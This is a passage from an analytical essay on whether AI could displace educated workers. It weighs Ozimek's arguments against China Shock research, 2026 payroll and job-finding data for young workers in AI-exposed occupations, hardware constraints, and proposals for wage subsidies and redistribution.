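In June, Garcia put a version of this objection to Ozimek, asking whether highly educated workers would necessarily adapt again when the new shock was "much more specifically targeting them". Ozimek cited the Great Recession, coal and the long record of lower unemployment among educated workers. He added that they have "better second, third, fourth, and fifth options". Someone near the top of the job ladder can take a slightly worse job, but someone at the bottom may have no option except unemployment.

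This reply is only partly convincing. The record since 1940 covers many recessions and technologies, so it is evidence that education helps people adapt. But none of the cases Ozimek cited involved a machine becoming able to do a large share of graduate work across the economy, and his reply assumes that the second and third options will still be there. Some would be, since even on the broadest definition 73% of workers are outside the exposed group, many of them in teaching, nursing, skilled trades and management. But moving into some of these jobs takes years of training or a license, so it would matter a great deal how quickly AI displaced workers.

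The speed of job losses also affects how easily high-wage workers can leave before layoffs begin. Earlier research on mass layoffs found that high- and low-skilled workers suffered about equally, which seems to contradict the China Shock results. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to when workers left. High-wage workers were more likely to leave a struggling firm before its mass layoffs, presumably often by choice, while low-wage workers were more likely to leave during them. Imports rose over many years, so workers had time to see trouble coming. If an employer replaced a whole department with AI within a few months, its better-paid staff would have less time to leave.

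David Autor, the MIT economist behind much of the China Shock research, argued in a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema that AI could help people with less training make decisions that now require doctors, lawyers or software engineers. He hopes this would help rebuild the middle class. Ozimek treats scarce skills as protection for the people who have them, but on Autor's account AI could make some of those skills less scarce, in which case experts could keep their jobs but earn less.

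### Trading down

Ozimek's account of the job ladder is a better argument against mass unemployment than against serious harm. Suppose an analyst earning $100,000 loses that job and a month later takes one that pays $60,000. The unemployment rate would hardly change, but the analyst would have lost 40% of their income and perhaps a profession that took years to enter.

Much of the harm in the China Shock was of this kind. Among the steadily employed workers in *Trade Adjustment*, even the lowest-paid third worked in almost as many years as similar workers in less exposed industries. Their 1.2-year loss came almost entirely from lower annual earnings, which were about 8% below those of the less exposed workers. Some of them were probably out of work for part of a year, which can't be seen in records that give only annual totals. But the figure Ozimek uses to show who recovers mostly measures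 lost pay, and is a poor measure of how long people were unemployed.

When Garcia asked in June whether adapting meant getting a new job, Ozimek set a higher standard: "Suffered no earnings loss." By that standard, a graduate who takes a lower-paying job has not adapted, even if they are never unemployed for long.

Displaced workers who take lower-level jobs can also harm the workers they compete with. If former analysts apply for jobs as office managers, some office managers will have to look for lower-level work themselves, where they compete with people who never went to college. *Places versus People* found such downward moves in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, where middle earners became more likely to fall into the lowest-paid third. If enough graduates are displaced, unemployment could rise most among less educated workers whose tasks AI can't do.

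## Is AI already costing jobs, and what if the shock is larger than he expects?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States so far. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.3% in March. But hiring has slowed, and young people in occupations exposed to AI have done much worse than other workers.

The unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so even if all of the million wanted work, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Some analysts read the report as a sign of full employment, but Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit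 Union, called it "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" economy.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who updated their study in August 2026. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the Eloundou task ratings, then compare employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

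| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

If young workers in the exposed occupations had kept pace with their less exposed peers, their employment would be at 110% of its 2022 level. It is at 89%, which is 19% lower than that. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025.

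Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in both groups became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest. Ozimek's evidence on recovery has little bearing on this, because it covers people who lost a job, whereas a graduate whom no accounting firm will hire has not lost one and has no experience to offer the next employer. New graduates also start near the bottom of the job ladder, so they have fewer lower-level jobs to fall back on.

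Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. In one regression, young workers' employment fell 18 percentage points further in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates leaves that figure unchanged. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it to 9 points, and adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. Employers may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may have reduced demand for graduates in particular, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

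Other details support a role for AI. The gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But employment trends in the more and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

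Researchers at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) have been more skeptical about AI's role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Ozimek's co-author Goldschlag as further evidence that exposed jobs have not seen widespread losses. One reader summarized EIG's March 2026 post on young adults as arguing that the real mystery is age, not education. If young people without degrees have lost ground too, AI is a less obvious explanation, because it mostly threatens graduate work. But another reader suggested that graduates who lose out to AI may take lower-level jobs. In that case, AI could be hurting both groups, and comparing them would hide its effect.

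Most other researchers also find a small effect confined to the young. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas linked AI exposure to falling employment only for younger workers in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, and inferred a slight effect on total unemployment. According to CIO Dive, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while older workers' rate held steady. They described AI's role as "narrow, early and age-specific". Even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that the company saw no significant impact on the US labor market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

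All this fits Ozimek's view that a severe shock is not the most likely outcome. It fits Amodei's forecast almost as well, because a wave of job losses due by 2030 might not show up yet in 2026, and it could plausibly start with a hiring freeze for juniors.

### Longer searches for work

The data fit Ozimek's case less well on recovery, the part he is surest of. In the formula for the unemployment rate, the term that has changed so far is *f*, the share of the unemployed who find work each month. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are not losing jobs faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

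Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, found the same pattern among workers with stable careers. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they report that people with steady employment histories had the largest fall in job-finding. Their companion brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), splits these workers by occupation. Before 2023, the rates at which workers in AI-exposed and less exposed occupations left unemployment moved closely together, except in the early 2000s, when personal computers were spreading. Since 2023, the rate has fallen faster for the exposed group.

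Ozimek expects workers like these to adapt best. They may still find work sooner than less educated workers do, and a longer search does not necessarily mean a permanent loss of earnings. The Richmond measure is also rough, because it counts people who give up looking as having left unemployment, and its exposure scores date from 2020, before ChatGPT. But if AI were going to leave experienced office workers unable to find work, one would expect the first sign to be slower job-finding in their occupations.

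The effect on the whole economy is still limited. Borovičková and Macaluso calculate that steady workers in exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. Workers in less exposed occupations account for roughly half, so AI is probably not the main reason finding a job has become harder.

### If AI arrives faster

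The Economic Innovation Group's June article describes two scenarios that could undermine its conclusion. In one, AI displaces workers much faster than Chinese imports did, because replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an AI agent. Garcia asked what would happen if the whole shock arrived within two years.

Ozimek answers that AI runs on hardware, which takes time to build. Data centers already face political opposition, and the price of information processing equipment has risen at its fastest pace since 1959. He told The New Bazaar that this had happened while AI was "not even displacing workers yet". Enough computing power to replace 5, 10 or 15 million people would push up the price of AI and energy, and employers would replace workers more slowly.

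But the amount of work AI can do depends on software as well as chips, and better algorithms usually reduce the computing power a task needs. Suppose existing hardware could do the work of 1 million people, and the stock of hardware grows 50% a year. Reaching the equivalent of 10 million people would take nearly six years. If better algorithms also halved the hardware needed for each person's work every year, it would take just over two.

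Scarce hardware would protect some workers less than others. When AI is expensive, employers gain most by using it to replace their best-paid staff, who are heavily represented in the most exposed occupations. An employer that expects AI to improve can also stop recruiting juniors long before it has the computing power to replace anyone.

A halt to construction would also put jobs at risk. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November, a month when the economy as a whole lost jobs. Garcia recalled that a long jobless recovery followed the collapse of dot-com shares in the early 2000s. Ozimek replied that a burst AI bubble would be bad but familiar, and that governments know how to respond to an ordinary slump.

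### If AI displaces more people

In the other scenario, AI displaces most or all of the 27% of workers in the broadest exposed group, which is 5.7 times as large as the China Shock group. The June article accepts that the job losses and the collapse in spending could then be "enormous". Garcia asked about a larger shock, in which robots and AI together threaten 90% to 95% of the workforce.

Ozimek replies that national policy works better against a national shock than a local one. The Federal Reserve could do little for a single factory town, but if people across the country lost their jobs and cut their spending, it could lower interest rates, and Congress could cut taxes or spend more.

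That would help to the extent that employers lacked customers. If they had customers but preferred AI to people, much of the extra spending would buy output that AI produces. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has warned that the Fed may be unable to respond to job losses from AI without risking higher inflation, according to Market Realist. Inflation was already 3.7% in the November figures, above the Fed's 2% target. Ozimek seems to accept part of this, because he told Garcia that he would turn to a wage subsidy if demand for workers stayed low even after fiscal and monetary policy had taken effect.

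He also argues that job losses on this scale would require very fast economic growth, which would create work elsewhere and give government more money to spend. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) writes that people who predict both rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what all the new output would be used for. Somebody has to buy it, and much of what rich buyers want involves other people's work.

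But heavy job losses don't always require large gains in productivity. Suppose AI can do the work of an $80,000 employee for $75,000. The employer has a reason to switch but saves only $5,000. Across 10 million such jobs, employers would save $50 billion a year, less than 0.2% of US output, while workers would lose $800 billion in pay. Growth would be fast only if AI were far cheaper than the people it replaced or did much more work. This puts Ozimek's replies in tension, because scarcer hardware makes AI more expensive and so reduces the growth that comes with each lost job.

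### Who would get the gains

Even very fast growth would not automatically benefit displaced workers. Ozimek writes in the February Economic Innovation Group article that typical workers' pay has lagged behind average pay in recent decades, and that AI could widen the gap. He thinks government can fix this by redistributing income, which he calls "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge".

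A reader called this "utterly ridiculous", given the opposition to even the modest redistribution the country has now. Ozimek's answer, in the June interview, was that slow progress and long spells of unemployment over the past 25 years produced waves of populism on the left and right, which he takes as a sign that American politics responds when people are unhappy with the economy. He doesn't expect a democracy to do nothing while a few people take all the gains.

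The China Shock is an awkward precedent for this. Voters in the hardest-hit places were unhappy, but when Garcia remarked that no policy tried there had worked, Ozimek largely agreed. Populism is evidence that voters react, but not that governments then help them. Displaced lawyers and programmers might have more political influence than factory workers did but, as Garcia suggested in February, they might use it to slow automation down instead of asking for a share of its profits.

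Others doubt that technology is the main obstacle to higher pay. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blames slow wage growth on policy decisions that gave employers too much power over their staff. On that view, redistributing income would leave the cause in place.

### The wage subsidy

Ozimek believes that work matters for people's well-being, so he wants government to do more than send them money. The wage subsidy he and Glasner proposed for low-paid work would cover much more of the labor market in a severe AI shock.

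Suppose a worker would add $12 an hour to a restaurant's takings but won't work for less than $20. Without a subsidy, no wage suits both sides. If the government adds $10 an hour, the restaurant can pay $11 and the worker receives $21. But a subsidy can't create a job if employers have no use for people at all, so Ozimek's argument depends on the human touch to preserve some demand for their work.

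In the February Economic Innovation Group interview, he imagined a subsidy of $40 an hour for anyone who could find a job, with government paying "a percentage of the bill", but he didn't say what percentage. If 10 million people each worked 2,000 hours a year, their pay at $40 an hour would come to $800 billion. Government would owe $400 billion if it paid half. The full $800 billion is roughly 2.5% of US output, which a country growing very quickly could afford. It would be much harder to find in the case where AI saved employers only $50 billion.

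The subsidy's cost also depends on who qualifies. Millions of people already work for less than $40 an hour and would expect the same help. If 100 million workers received an average of $10 an hour, the subsidy would cost $2 trillion a year. Restricting it to people displaced by AI would be cheaper, but employers would have a reason to hire them in place of other low-paid workers. Officials would also have to decide whose job AI had taken. Some employers would also cut wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference.

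In the same answer, Ozimek suggested growth might allow the government to abolish income taxes. Personal income tax provides about half of federal revenue, so a government that did both would need to raise far more from other sources, such as profits or consumption.

Ozimek told Garcia in June that the safety net should catch people whether they lose a job to a robot, imports or a change in fashion. Recent data offer some support for such broad help. Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that retraining aimed at AI-exposed occupations would miss most of the people who now struggle to find work. Ozimek would also prefer to act before a shock, by getting more skilled people to live in places that have fallen behind. That approach suits former factory towns better than the cities most exposed to AI, which already have plenty of graduates.

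Ozimek does not want to slow AI down. He dismissed a six-month pause in research because no amount of planning can prevent every bad use of a powerful technology, but he was discussing AI companions and other possible misuse, not jobs. Part of his own argument supports a delay to protect workers. He thinks lasting joblessness is most likely when AI automates people's second careers soon after their first, and he relies on slow construction of data centers to make that less likely. Six months would make little difference to someone who needs years to retrain, but his objection to a pause doesn't settle whether a longer or more gradual slowdown would help.
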